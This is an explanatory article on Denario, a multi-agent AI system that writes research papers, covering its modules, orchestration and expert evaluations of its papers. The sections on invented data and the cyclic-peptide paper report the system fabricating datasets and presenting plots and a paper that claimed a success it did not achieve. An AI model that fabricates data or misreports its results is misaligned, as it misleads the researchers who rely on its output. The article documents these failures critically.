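# Denario, a multi-agent AI research assistant that writes scientific papers

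## What is Denario, and what is it built from?

Denario is an open-source system that uses many AI agents to carry out a computational research project, from idea to written paper. The user supplies either a dataset and its description or just a description of a problem. Denario can then propose a research question, search the literature for earlier answers, plan an analysis, write and run the code, draw plots, and draft and review a paper. Each task has its own module, so a researcher who already has an idea and a method can use Denario for only the analysis. Its developers present it as an assistant to scientists, not a substitute for them.

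Three people led the work: Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro of the Flatiron Institute in New York, Boris Bolliet of the University of Cambridge, and Pablo Villanueva-Domingo of the Computer Vision Center at the Autonomous University of Barcelona. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 30 October 2025) describes the system. Most of its more than 250 pages reproduce thirteen papers that Denario generated. Many of its 36 authors are astrophysicists, but others work in zoology, chemical engineering, medicine and computational biology, and a few work at Infosys and Google DeepMind. The Simons Foundation's *Meet Denario* also lists philosophy among their fields. Team members used this expertise to judge the papers that Denario generated in their own disciplines.

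### From cosmology to a general assistant

The project grew out of cosmology. In 2024 a group that included Bolliet built a set of language-model agents that could measure basic parameters of the universe from a new telescope dataset, but a person had to review every response and decide what came next. *Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement with Cmbagent, a system of about 30 agents that works on a given task without further human input. In a statement that the software project AG2 (2025) published in April of that year, Bolliet reported that Cmbagent was already being used in economics, banking and education.

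Denario uses Cmbagent mainly to write and run analysis code. In July 2025 Denario was still unreleased, and its developers had recently renamed it from AstroPilot. Xu and colleagues appended a paper it generated to their own. The generated paper lists its author as "AstroPilot" and the affiliation as "Anthropic, Gemini & OpenAI servers. Planet Earth."

The old name survives in AstroPilot-AI, the label under which the team publishes its code. The team dates version 1.0 of Denario to 3 November 2025. At the end of November 2026, the newest release on PyPI, the public index of Python software, was 1.0.1. Its installation files have the same listed sizes as those of version 1.0.0, which suggests a very small correction. Anyone who installs the package today therefore gets something close to the system in the 2025 paper.

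The developers still use and present it, though. In December 2025, Cmbagent won a first-place award at a NeurIPS 2025 competition, and a May 2026 talk, also called *The Denario project* (2026), presented Denario as publicly available. Some of the developers also contributed to *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), which reports a newer demonstration. In it, Denario identified without help the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of "ghosts", a kind of unphysical instability.

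### Earlier machines that did research

Attempts to automate research are older than language models. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trace them back to Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied gene function. Adam formed hypotheses, tested them in physical experiments using laboratory robotics, interpreted the results and repeated the cycle. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues credit it as the first machine to generate scientific knowledge independently of humans. Adam's developers followed it with Eve, which searched for drugs. Another forerunner, the Automated Statistician, turned a dataset into a written statistical report, which is perhaps closer to what Denario does.

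Language models then led to many such systems within a couple of years. Sakana AI's AI Scientist, from 2024, was built to take machine-learning research from idea to finished paper, and Denario borrows one of its procedures for checking whether an idea is new. Google's co-scientist focuses on generating and refining hypotheses. Denario stands out from these systems mostly for the range of disciplines in which its team tried it. Unlike Adam, it has no laboratory. It can analyse data, run simulations and generate data by computation, but people have to supply any new measurements.

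### Language models, agents and orchestration

A large language model is an AI model, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text and code in response to a prompt. It cannot run code by itself, so other software has to run any program it writes and report the result. Denario supplies this software and divides the work among agents. An agent is a program, usually a language model with a specialised prompt and sometimes tools, that carries out one kind of task. Two agents can share the same underlying model. Cmbagent's "engineer" and "researcher" differ in their instructions (the engineer writes Python code, while the researcher reasons and interprets), in the information they receive, and in what the surrounding software does with their output.

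A multi-agent system needs rules for which agent acts next, what information it receives and when the work ends. These rules are called orchestration, and Denario takes them from two open-source frameworks.

AG2 organizes work as conversations among agents, which may be language models, ordinary software tools or people. A programmer defines the agents and sets up their chats. These can run one after another, in a group, or nested, with a whole side conversation counting as a single turn in the main one. Conditions determine when one agent hands over to another. All of Cmbagent runs on AG2, and Chi Wang, one of AG2's creators, is an author of both the Cmbagent and Denario papers.

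LangGraph represents the work as a flow chart, which may contain branches and loops. Each node is something the program can call, such as an agent or a function, and the connections between nodes determine the possible routes. A shared record, called the graph state, passes from node to node, and each node can read it and add to it. Denario's paper-writing module is built almost entirely in LangGraph, while its analysis module exists only in Cmbagent. A few modules have both a fast LangGraph version and a slower Cmbagent version.

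Users choose which language models the agents use. The 2025 paper lists models from OpenAI (GPT-4o to GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.0 and 2.5) and Anthropic (Claude 3.7 to 4.5). Users can add others, and the package description doesn't list a newer set. The team mostly used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini for coding, and preferred Claude or OpenAI's reasoning models for criticism and review. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues made these choices by "trial and error rather than systematic evaluation". That is a reasonable way to get a tool working, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because a weak paper might reflect either the system's design or the model used in one of the roles.

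### Planning and Control

When Denario uses Cmbagent, the agents follow a procedure called Planning and Control, a term from robotics. They split a task into steps, then carry them out in order.

Planning begins when an agent selects which other agents may take part. A planner then drafts a plan, a plan reviewer comments on it, and the planner revises it. The number of review rounds is adjustable, but the team generally sets it to one because it found that more rounds often produced plans that were "overly complex and ineffective". The user can also cap the number of steps. Typical plans have between 3 and 8, partly because the text that the agents must process grows during a session, which raises the cost. Each step in the finished plan contains a sub-task, the agent responsible, and a list of specific actions.

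The following plan is invented, for a file of daily temperatures from forty weather stations and the question of whether nights are warming faster than days:

| Step | Sub-task | Agent | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare the data | Engineer | Read the file; drop stations with many missing days; print how many remain |
| 2 | Measure the trends | Engineer | Fit a line to each station's yearly average of daytime highs and of night-time lows; plot both |
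| 3 | Report the results | Researcher | Give the average trends with their uncertainties; interpret the plots |

In the second phase, a control agent takes over and hands step 1 to the engineer, which writes the code. Another agent tidies the code, and a third runs it on the user's computer. An interpreter agent then reads the outcome and decides what to do next. If the code ran, the control agent records the step as completed and moves on. If it crashed, the engineer normally tries again with the interpreter's suggestions. If a missing Python package caused the crash, an installer agent fetches the package first.

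Cmbagent wipes the agents' chat history between steps and carries over only a shared record, which includes the final code of earlier steps, what that code printed and anything the researcher agent wrote. Xu and colleagues found that this typically cuts the cost of a session by about half. In the invented example, the engineer would start step 2 with the code and printed output of step 1, but without the failed attempts.

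A session ends successfully when the last step is complete. The program stops with the task unfinished if the number of failed code executions reaches a maximum that the user sets. Agents may also exchange only a limited number of messages, 500 by default, because they can otherwise loop forever on a bug they cannot fix. These safeguards mostly catch code that does not run, and would not usually catch code that runs but computes the wrong quantity.

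Xu and colleagues compared the planning procedure with a simpler "one shot" mode on five sets of ten problems from DS-1000, a collection of programming exercises that use common Python libraries. Planning raised the success rate from 66% to 78%, a gain of only six problems, three of them in a single set. They also gave Cmbagent a real cosmology task, which was to download measurements of 580 exploding stars, fit a standard model of the expanding universe to them, and comment on the result. It drew up a six-step plan, with five steps for the engineer and the last for the researcher agent, and solved the task on its first run. This is more impressive than the exercises, but the dataset and method are well known, and the user had specified in some detail what to fit and which plots to make. The result is decent evidence that the procedure can carry out a well-defined analysis, but rather weak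 evidence about open-ended research.

The design's main restriction is that the plan cannot change after the planning phase, which matters when the research is open-ended. Suppose the output of step 1 in the weather example shows that half the stations moved to new sites in 1995. A move can itself shift the recorded temperatures, so a climatologist would stop and add a step to correct for it, but cmbagent cannot. The engineer agent might allow for the move within step 2, since it receives the output of step 1, but cmbagent will still continue to step 3 as planned.

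Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues conceded the point, writing "This is not how research is done," and proposed a version that would reconsider the remaining steps after each one. At the start of December 2026, the package description from CMBAgents, the group that publishes Cmbagent, still gave the older arrangement, in which the planner and the reviewer settle a plan and the agents then execute it step by step.

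### Running it

Denario is free under the GPLv3 licence, and there are three usual ways to run it. Programmers can install the Python package and call the modules from a script, with about one line of code for each stage. They can also supply their own idea, method or results instead of generating them. A graphical interface runs the same modules in a browser on the user's own machine, but the user has to start each one in turn. A web demo on the hosting site Hugging Face is useful for a quick trial because it needs no installation, but it may offer less storage and computing power.

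Denario uses language models through companies' paid online services. The 2025 version could not use open models running on the researcher's own computer, but the team planned to add support for them.

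## How does Denario turn a description of data into a paper?

Denario's modules pass their work along as files in a project folder. Each module reads what the user and earlier modules have saved there and adds a file of its own. A researcher can open any of these files and correct or replace it before starting the next module. A run that uses all six modules fills the folder in this order:

| Module | Reads | Writes |
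|---|---|---|
| Idea | input.md | idea.md |
| Literature | input.md, idea.md | literature.md |
| Methods | input.md, idea.md | methods.md |
| Analysis | input.md, idea.md, methods.md | results.md and plots |
| Paper | input.md, idea.md, methods.md, results.md and plots | paper.pdf |
| Review | paper.pdf and, optionally, input.md | referee.md |

One of the published runs, on asteroids, is easy to follow because the data are simple and astronomers already knew much of what it found.

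### The input text

Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues compiled data from several catalogues on more than 35,000 asteroids that orbit between Mars and Jupiter. They gave Denario twelve files, each pairing the asteroids' identification numbers with one property, such as diameter, distance from the Sun or spectral type (a classification by reflected light that indicates composition). In the input text, they described each file and listed the computing power available. They asked for "an interesting project for a PhD thesis", with state-of-the-art methods and lots of plots, but did not give a research question.

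Because almost every module reads the input text, a mistake in it can spread through the whole run. For another paper, the team supplied the output of a neural network that solves Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. The input text first said the data covered different starting conditions at a fixed viscosity, then correctly listed viscosity among the quantities that varied. The finished paper treated viscosity as fixed throughout. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues blame their own misleading prompt, but they also count the outcome as a sign of robustness, because Denario followed its instructions instead of repeating the literature. That seems generous, since a human assistant given contradictory instructions would probably have asked which was right, and an end-to-end run has no step for asking the user.

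### Proposing an idea

Two agents develop the idea. One, idea_maker, proposes research projects, and the other, idea_hater, criticises their feasibility, scientific value and relevance to the data.

In the fast version, idea_maker proposes one idea, then improves or replaces it in response to criticism. After three rounds, it revises the idea once more. This takes about 15 seconds with Gemini 2.0 Flash and costs little or nothing.

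The slower version uses Planning and Control. idea_maker proposes five ideas, picks two and improves them after criticism, then chooses one after a second round of criticism. It reports the chosen idea as a paper title with a five-sentence description. With GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the two roles, this took about 4 minutes and cost about $1 in 2025. The planner also tailors the agents' instructions to the dataset. For a database of solar cells, for example, it suggested that idea_maker consider materials, fabrication and stability. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues think this could produce better ideas, but they don't compare the two versions.

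In the asteroid run, the chosen project was to map how size and composition vary together across the asteroids' orbits.

### Checking whether the idea is new

The literature module starts with a novelty agent, which reads the idea and the input text and gives one of three answers: new, not new, or a search query. A query goes to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, which returns titles and abstracts for the agent to consider before it answers again. Once the agent decides whether the idea is new, a second agent writes the report. Users can also check the idea's novelty with Owl, a literature-search agent built by the research organisation FutureHouse.

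If repeated searches find nothing relevant, the module counts the idea as new once it reaches a maximum number of rounds. That default is risky because a poorly worded query can miss existing work. The standard for novelty is also fairly lenient. The agent considers the dataset because, in some fields, applying a standard technique to new data counts as original research.

The asteroid paper illustrates the difficulty. Its main finding about composition was that stony "S-type" asteroids dominate the inner belt and carbon-rich "C-types" the outer belt. The domain experts judged the results sound but not fundamentally new, since astronomers had already established both this pattern and the families of related asteroids that the paper recovered. According to its introduction, the pattern was already known and the paper's contribution is a joint map of size and composition. A search for that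 exact combination could plausibly find nothing, even though the main findings were old.

No other module reads the novelty report. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues designed it this way so that a person decides whether an idea is original. However, a script that calls all the modules in turn will still analyse an idea that the literature module has just reported as not new. The introductory example that AstroPilot-AI publishes with the package skips the novelty check. The Simons Foundation says the literature agents assure scientists that an idea is novel and "informed by previous work", but the quoted claim is too strong, because the search comes after the idea and doesn't change it.

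Users can bring earlier research into a run by putting links to arXiv preprints in the input text. Denario downloads the papers, summarises them with a language model and adds the summaries to the input text for the later modules to use.

### Planning and running the analysis

The methods module turns the idea into a research plan. Its prompt is for the kind of description a senior researcher might give an assistant, with no discussion of limitations or future work. The fast version takes about 15 seconds and is free with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it takes about 90 seconds and costs about $0.10, but the plan is typically much more detailed. The Planning and Control version takes about 4 minutes and costs about $0.50, and Denario's developers warn that it may not produce a better plan.

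At this stage, no agent has opened the data, so the plan can rest only on the user's description and what the language model learned in training. The fast prompt still calls for a rationale "derived from the exploratory data analysis", a first look at the data that no module has yet done.

The analysis module carries out the plan with Cmbagent. The engineer agent does most of the work, and the researcher agent usually joins only at the last step, to write a report of about 2,000 words on the results. The researcher cannot open saved files, so the engineer's prompt includes an instruction to print every number the researcher will need. The paper-writing agents receive only the report and the plots from the analysis, and the prompt includes a warning that "everything else will be discarded".

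Each step costs about $0.30, so a six-step plan costs about $2. A simple analysis of less than a gigabyte of data typically takes 30 minutes on a personal computer. With the slower versions of the idea and methods modules, going from input text to written results takes about 40 minutes and costs about $3.50, at 2025 prices with 2025 models.

The asteroid analysis kept 35,623 asteroids with complete records. Of those at 2.2 times Earth's distance from the Sun, about 75% were S-types and fewer than 5% were C-types. At 3.2 times Earth's distance, fewer than 10% were S-types and about 47% were C-types. The code also grouped the asteroids by their orbits, and many of the groups matched known families. An attempt to predict an asteroid's size from its orbit mostly failed, explaining only 22% of the variation in size. The paper reported this failure plainly and attributed it to the random history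 of collisions.

Its interpretations deserve more caution. Typical diameters rose from about 3.6 km in the inner belt to 7.6 km in the outer belt, but small asteroids are harder to detect at greater distances, so the sample probably misses many of the distant ones. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues credit the paper with noting this bias, but the passage that reports the trend offers only physical explanations, such as more collisions in the inner belt.

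The paper's account of the Kirkwood gaps, zones that Jupiter's gravity has largely cleared of asteroids, has a similar weakness. Asteroids inside the gaps were larger on average than those far from them, and the paper concluded that the gaps lose small asteroids more readily than large ones. But asteroids just outside the gaps were slightly larger than those inside, which does not fit this explanation very well. Size also varies with distance from the Sun, and the paper reports no comparison of asteroids at similar distances. A human researcher could run that comparison in a few minutes. Denario's researcher agent writes its interpretation at the end of a fixed plan, with no steps left to test it.

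The researcher agent also has to interpret plots, apparently without seeing them, since its prompts describe only printed output. This may help explain an omission in another asteroid paper, about how the asteroids spin. One of its figures seemed to show features not discussed in the literature, but the text did not mention them. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues treat this as a case where human expertise is needed to recognise something new. They may be right, but an agent working from printed numbers would also have trouble noticing an unexpected shape in a figure.

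### Invented data

Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues report that when the code could not read the data at all, Denario sometimes made up a dataset and carried on. They therefore usually add "Do not create dummy data" to the input text, as they did for the asteroids. Other failures were easier to spot. When Denario could not read some files in a step-counting dataset, several of the resulting papers reported the problem, and some gave it a whole section.

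The team gives no figures on how well the prohibition works. It appears in the user's input text, not in the prompts the team published for the analysis module, so a new user unaware of the problem may leave it out. It also works only if the model that might invent the data follows it. An ordinary program could be a firmer safeguard, for example by checking that the analysis used as many records as the original file contains.

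### Writing the paper

The paper module produces what its developers call a draft, not a publication-ready paper. It first removes duplicate plots and selects keywords, then writes the title and abstract. Other agents write the introduction, methods, results and conclusions in that order, and each receives the sections already written.

An agent that can process images then writes captions for the plots, and another inserts the figures into the results section, seven at a time, because the models tend to leave some out when given many at once. Agents that look at the images can still miss mistakes. In a paper about gas flowing from one star to another, one figure was blank, and team members had to make a small change to the code to produce the intended plot.

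The module saves four versions of the paper:

1. The first complete draft, with figures.
2. A draft with a revised results section that refers to the figures.
3. A draft with citations.
4. A final draft, after another pass for clarity and formatting errors.

Errors in LaTeX, the typesetting language the module uses, can stop a draft from compiling. If the agents cannot fix the errors, a person can repair one of the saved versions.

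Citations are optional, and the team tends to add them only to papers that experts have already reviewed and selected, because of the cost. The module sends the written text to Perplexity, an AI search service, which suggests arXiv papers for particular sentences. A script then collects the bibliographic details. The agents therefore find sources after writing the claims, which is roughly the reverse of good practice. The asteroid paper cites the same 2024 work after four consecutive sentences about routine steps such as calculating averages and drawing histograms. A question mark appears in several places where a reference should be.

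A more serious problem is that the asteroid paper's methods section seems to describe the plan as well as what the code did. It lists several kinds of model for predicting size and composition, but the results section describes building only two. It also leaves open which of two statistical tests the analysis used, though the results section names one. This is probably because the paper agents receive methods.md, which the methods module wrote before the analysis began. A language model can easily describe planned work in the past tense by mistake, and a reader could not detect this without the code.

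### Reviewing the paper

The review module converts each page of the PDF into an image and passes the images to a language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model is instructed to write a referee's report that identifies all flaws and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. If the results are poor, it must judge whether they are a real surprise or come from a failed strategy, and treat the paper as bad if the strategy failed. It then scores the paper from 0 (very bad) to 9 (amazing).

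Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues found that some reports went beyond presentation and identified logical flaws or assumptions that undermined a paper's conclusions. But the module receives neither the code nor the data, so it might criticize the explanation of the Kirkwood gaps, for example, but could not check whether the engineer had calculated the average sizes correctly. Denario saves the report in referee.md without revising the paper, and a person has to decide what to do with it.

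### The cyclic-peptide paper

The worst failure the team describes was in computational biology, where Denario had to generate possible molecular structures for cyclic peptides (short chains of amino acids joined into a ring). The literature already contains good solutions to this problem, based on linear algebra and optimisation. Denario's agents outlined plausible strategies, but their code kept producing structures with serious geometric flaws, and adding more detailed requirements to the prompt did not help.

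After several attempts, Denario produced a paper that claimed success, with supporting plots. Team members could not find the solutions. The code lacked the numerical solver that the method depended on, and the paper's section about the solver was vague and abstract. A referee with only the PDF might have noticed the vagueness but could not have established that the solver was missing.

Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. They suspect that descriptions of solutions were easy to find in the literature, while the working code was buried in large software packages with licence requirements. They also think the paper-writing agent probably relied on its prior knowledge rather than the results of the calculations.

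The misleading plots presumably came from the earlier analysis module, because the paper module writes captions for plots but does not draw them. If so, some analysis code must have run and produced plots that showed success without solving the problem. Cmbagent's limit on failed executions would not stop such code, because it did not crash. The paper agents would then have received the plots, probably with a confident report, but no code to check them against. The team does not trace where the plots came from, so this is an inference.

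The team saw this kind of "cheating" only once in its experiments, but it describes exhaustive validation of only some of its papers, so it may have missed other cases. It plans to give the paper module more information about the code and figures, and to add agents that check claims. If the paper agents had received the code in this case, they might have noticed that the solver was missing.

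## How good are the papers?

### The expert scores

Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues assigned each of the thirteen papers printed with their study to a domain expert from their own team. The experts gave scores from 0 (really bad) to 10 (really good), with 5 for a "normal" paper. Three papers scored below 5 and most scored above it, some as high as 8 or 9. The team concludes that Denario can produce reasonable and interesting papers, but calls the scores highly subjective.

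The experts' scores warrant caution. The experts belonged to the group presenting the system, and some had probably supplied the data and questions too. They also knew that the papers were AI-generated, which could have made them harsher or more easily impressed. We can't tell which, because no human-written papers were mixed in for comparison. Each paper also received only one score, so we don't know how much two experts would disagree.

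It is also unclear what "normal" means. One of the thirteen papers compared several models' predictions about a merger of two black holes. The team likened this paper to an undergraduate data-exploration project and thought it was not yet ready for a journal. They compare Denario in general to a good undergraduate or early graduate student. This is hard to reconcile with most of the papers being better than normal, unless "normal" means worse than a typical published paper.

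The thirteen papers came from a much larger pool. The Simons Foundation reports that the team ran Denario end to end hundreds of times, on datasets from 12 disciplines. Experts judged most of the outputs unsuitable, and only about 10% raised an intriguing question or finding. At that rate, even 200 runs would produce about 20 such outputs, more than the thirteen papers in the appendix.

Three of the thirteen printed papers scored below 5, so the team evidently did not print only its favourites. But it printed just one of four papers on malaria and one of seven on step counting, and the thirteen do not include the cyclic-peptide paper or five failed papers in pure mathematics. The 10% figure is probably the better guide for someone about to start a run, though it is a rough estimate and a paper can raise an intriguing question without being sound.

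The team checked one astrophysics paper more rigorously. An expert without access to Denario's code wrote new code to reproduce the paper's figures and claims, and obtained very similar results. This is good evidence that the paper's analysis was correct, and a much stronger check than Denario's review module can make from a PDF.

### A test with a published answer

A test in materials science is more informative than the scores because the testers already had an answer to compare with. Members of the team had published a study of salt water trapped between sheets of graphene, based on 91 simulations. The simulations varied the type and density of the chemical groups attached to the graphene, and the amount of salt. The study found that how freely water moves near the surface depends mainly on the type of group, and that denser coverage strengthens the effect.

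The testers gave Denario ten prompts about the same data, ranging from a broad question about how to design surfaces to complete instructions for the analysis. They scored the results from 0 to 3 on four measures: understanding of the context, choice of methods, scientific insight and novelty. Two of the ten runs failed completely.

The published averages leave out those two runs. The "success rates" published beside them are simply the averages divided by 3, so that a mean of 2.25 becomes 75%. The last two columns of this table count the failed runs as zero:

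| Measure | Mean, 8 completed runs | Published "success rate" | Mean, all 10 runs | Share of maximum, all 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 3.00 | 100% | 2.40 | 80% |
| Methods | 2.25 | 75% | 1.80 | 60% |
| Insight | 1.37 | 45% | 1.10 | 37% |
| Novelty | 1.00 | 33% | 0.80 | 27% |

Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues write that Denario correctly identified methods "in 75% of cases", but this doesn't follow from the average score. Six perfect scores and two zeros would give a mean of 2.25 out of 3, and so would two perfect scores and six 2s. The figures for all ten runs are also more realistic for users, because they still lose time and money when a run fails.

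The completed runs had serious faults too. Denario often missed the main published finding about chemical groups and coverage. Some of its diffusion rates, which measure how fast the water spreads, were wrong by roughly a factor of ten. Every completed run scored 1 for novelty because Denario suggested little beyond standard statistical tests.

The tests used published research as the answer, so a run could score well for insight without a sound analysis if the underlying model had learned about the original study in training. The testers saw signs that Denario sometimes relied on memorised information instead of the data.

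### How much the user contributes

The same testers found that Denario did much better with detailed instructions. Their example prompt contains ten numbered tasks and specifies the axes of the heatmaps and the names of the output files. It also directs Denario to diffusion rates that the researchers had already calculated. The testers compare the depth of the resulting paper to that of peer-reviewed work. Using Denario this way could save a researcher a lot of time, but in this example the researchers had already designed most of the study.

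The effect of guidance is easier to see in a chemistry project, where the team used the same simulation in three rounds and gave Denario more context each time. The simulation followed 30 copies of KYFIL, a short peptide that clumps together and can form gels for medical use.

In the first round, the team told Denario which Python tools to use but almost nothing about the chemistry. Denario mistook the 30 peptides for one large molecule, so it missed the clumping. For the second round, the team added a description of the system and a research abstract. Denario then measured which peptides touched and how large the clusters grew, as a competent specialist would, but went no further than standard practice.

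For the third round, the team supplied hypotheses and research questions. It suggested treating each cluster as a network, with peptides as the nodes and contacts as the links, and named several mathematical properties to calculate. One aim was to learn whether these properties could predict that a cluster would split. Denario carried out analyses that, according to Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, were new to the field.

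Much of that paper's novelty therefore came from the prompt. The team acknowledges that Denario had no insights a human expert would have missed, and values it mainly for speeding up the work. That seems right, but it also means that a high score for such a paper measures the combined work of Denario and an expert who already knew where earlier attempts had gone wrong.

The seven step-counting papers used motion-sensor recordings from 39 volunteers, with video to establish when each step occurred. At first, Denario tended to build programs that detected whether a person was walking during a two-second window, a more common task in the literature than counting steps. The team revised the prompt to insist on counting steps, and Denario then avoided the errors that the new prompt addressed.

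Even with better prompts, Denario's methods and results were usually worse when it pursued more original questions, such as how to recognise a person's gait wherever they wear the sensor. The expert still saved some of the ideas for future fellowship applications. This suggests that researchers can use Denario to find good questions even when they discard the papers it writes.

### Overconfidence in biology

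A user's guidance can also mislead. The four malaria papers analysed a public dataset of gene activity in individual parasite cells. In the input text, the user asked for genes that might control the parasite's change from one life stage to the next, and suggested looking for weakly active genes whose activity rises just before the activity of many others changes.

Each paper used a different strategy, and the domain experts admired Denario's creativity. They also found that the papers showed a good knowledge of the parasite's biology and used suitable standard tools. But the papers named candidate genes with far too much confidence. The changes in gene activity were too small relative to the variation in the measurements to support the claims. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues point out that the data might contain no clear answer, in which case the papers should have reported a negative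 result.

They suspect that Denario inherited this bias from the scientific literature, where negative results are less likely to appear. That is plausible, but the prompt may also have contributed. It included the user's suspicion, and Denario has no agent dedicated to finding evidence against such suspicions.

The protein-folding paper was also overconfident. It claimed quantitative agreement with experiments without giving any experimental figures or references, and it gave no uncertainties for its estimates.

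The references in the malaria papers were poor. In the printed paper, only 2 of 30 were about malaria or its parasites, and the other 28 were about methods for analysing gene activity. None of the four papers cited the study that had produced the dataset, although the user had named it in the input text. The printed paper also described a gene as a marker of male parasite cells when it is active only in female ones. With so few citations on malaria, a reader would struggle to trace the source of such a mistake.

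The team suggests that language models may favour papers on methods because other researchers cite them widely. A simpler possible explanation is that Denario takes its references from arXiv, which has many papers on computational methods but relatively few on malaria.

The references in a paper on American fertility clinics were also marginally relevant at best. The team attributes this to Denario's reliance on open preprints, which are seldom used in that field. But the question was good. Denario examined how much each clinic's success rates varied from year to year during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the domain experts thought researchers had neglected. The experts would probably want to redo the statistics, but they considered the paper a useful starting point.

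### Pure mathematics

Denario did much worse in pure mathematics. The team gave it an open question about balls of equal size. Any collection of such balls has a pattern of overlaps, which is the list of groups that share a point. The question was whether every possible pattern can arise this way if the space has enough dimensions. A related question was whether unions of equal balls can approximate certain complicated shapes.

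Denario generated five papers, using both a short and a longer version of the input text. The papers had titles, abstracts and phrases such as "main theorem", but no formal statements or proofs. One paper introduced a new condition that is either trivially true or trivially false, depending on how one reads it.

These papers don't show what AI can do in mathematics now, since AI systems proved major open problems in 2026. Denario would probably do better with a newer model, but its design would still be poorly suited to mathematics. Its analysis module can detect crashes by running code, but Denario has no comparable module for checking proofs.

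### The strongest papers

One of the best papers was about the relationship between the mass of a galaxy's stars and the mass of its central black hole. The data came from 1,000 computer simulations containing about 720,000 galaxies. Each simulation used different settings for the universe's basic properties and for the energy that exploding stars and black holes release into their surroundings.

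The team first had Cmbagent reorganise the data and write a detailed numerical description, then added the description to Denario's input text. The first paper found interesting trends, but some of its methods were too simple. The team kept the idea and asked for more sophisticated methods, and Denario produced a new analysis and paper.

According to this version, exploding stars have the greatest effect on the relationship in small galaxies, while energy from black holes matters most in massive ones. Astronomers already thought that these processes dominate in small and large galaxies respectively, but the team believes that nobody had established this result with these simulations. The team estimates that a student would need weeks or months to do the same work. This is good evidence that Denario is useful as an assistant, though humans again contributed substantially.

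One paper particularly impressed the team. It used tensor trains, a technique for compressing large arrays of numbers that is common in quantum physics. Its data were 1,000 "merger trees", which record how clumps of dark matter combined over time. The aim was to estimate from a tree how much matter the simulated universe contains and how strongly that matter clusters. The trees came from only 40 simulations, so there were 40 different pairs of values to learn from.

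The Simons Foundation presents this paper as an example of Denario's ability to bring in ideas from other fields. But the user had asked for tensor trains in the input text. Denario's contribution was to work out how to apply them, which was still difficult:

1. It divided each tree into smaller branches, wherever clumps merged or their properties changed sharply.
2. It described each branch with physical measurements and with features learned by a neural network.
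3. It compressed the description of the whole tree, up to 60 branches with 74 features each, into 202 numbers.
4. It used those numbers to estimate the two properties.

The estimates were accurate, but the paper reported that a simple linear regression on general features of each tree did slightly better. The paper shows that the elaborate method can work, but gives little reason to use it for this problem. The team ran the project on a laptop and trained the neural network for only five passes through the data, so it expects more data and longer training to improve the results.

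Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues announced on 9 October 2025 that Agents4Science 2025 had accepted the paper. At this conference, AI systems serve as both primary authors and reviewers. The team said the conference accepted 48 of about 250 submissions. Only five of the accepted papers were fully AI-generated, and Denario's received the maximum score.

This is a respectable result, but it mostly shows how AI reviewers rated the paper against other AI-written work. A human cosmologist would probably ask why anyone should prefer the complicated method when the simple one did better.

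### A symmetry in modified gravity

In a more recent project, physicists examined one of Denario's proposals in depth. Some theories extend Einstein's theory of gravity by adding a scalar field, which has a single value at each point in space and time. Many of these theories have ghost instabilities because their energy has no lower limit. A family called DHOST theories avoids ghosts through exact relations among their terms, but quantum effects can disturb these relations. A suitable symmetry might preserve those relations.

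In *AI-Assisted Exploration*, Braga, Jimenez and Matarrese (2026) used Denario to look for such a symmetry. They worked in 14 rounds, checking Denario's code and output each time and revising the prompt. Denario eventually proposed a combined change to the scalar field and the metric, the quantity that describes the geometry of space and time. This change appeared to leave the original theory unaffected.

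*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* credits Denario with finding the symmetries "on its own", which is misleading because physicists steered it through 14 rounds. Raul Jimenez is an author of both works and of the 2025 Denario paper. But Braga and Matarrese are not among Denario's authors, so the project is closer to an outside evaluation than the thirteen expert scores are.

In the first version of their article, from April 2026, Braga and colleagues concluded that the symmetry was the underlying reason the theory stayed free of ghosts. They had derived one set of conditions from the symmetry and another from a standard stability analysis, and the two were identical. A revised version, which cites work from August 2026, reaches a much more limited conclusion.

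The revised argument starts with two metrics related by this equation:

g̃ = C g − D ∂φ ∂φ

Here φ is the scalar field, ∂φ is its rate of change across space and time, and C and D can be constants or functions. Suppose the physics depends only on g̃, as it does when g̃ is the metric in Einstein's theory. Then φ can change freely as long as g changes to compensate, which keeps g̃ the same. Denario had found a case of this compensating change.

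The symmetry exists because φ has no physical effect. The theory is ordinary gravity written in unfamiliar variables, with φ added. In a theory that adds new physics to Einstein's, φ must have dynamics of its own. The symmetry then disappears, so it cannot provide the protection the physicists had hoped for.

Braga and colleagues derived the new results themselves and checked the algebra with computer tests. They also inserted deliberate errors, such as wrong signs, to confirm that the tests would catch them. These checks support the equations but do not show that every DHOST theory is stable, and the revised article does not claim this.

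Denario's proposal was still useful, because it led the physicists to a more general account of when such symmetries exist. But it was easy to misinterpret. Braga and colleagues reported checking every result and intermediate step in the first version, but later had to change their interpretation.

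## Should research be automated in this way?

Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues write that their goal is to build an assistant, "not to automate science." They argue that a researcher with a fixed amount of time must choose between examining a few questions closely and examining many superficially. Denario can do the superficial work, which took about 30 minutes and $4 per paper in 2025, and people can then pursue whatever looks promising. It also makes risky projects more practical, because few researchers would spend six months on an idea that might never lead to a publication, but many would spend an afternoon on it.

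This is a sensible way to use a tool with a low success rate. If about one run in ten produces an intriguing question, finding one takes about $40 and a few hours of computing. The time an expert needs to identify that run is probably the larger expense.

The developers also claim that faster drafting could make research better. Students and postdocs work to deadlines, so a quicker first draft would leave them more time for thinking and better methods. The developers expect most users to spend the time this way but offer no evidence. They also warn that academia rewards publication counts, and that tools like Denario could cause a "deluge of low-quality papers". This warning undermines their claim, because a student who saves three months before applying for jobs could either improve one paper or write two more, and a hiring committee that counts papers would reward writing more.

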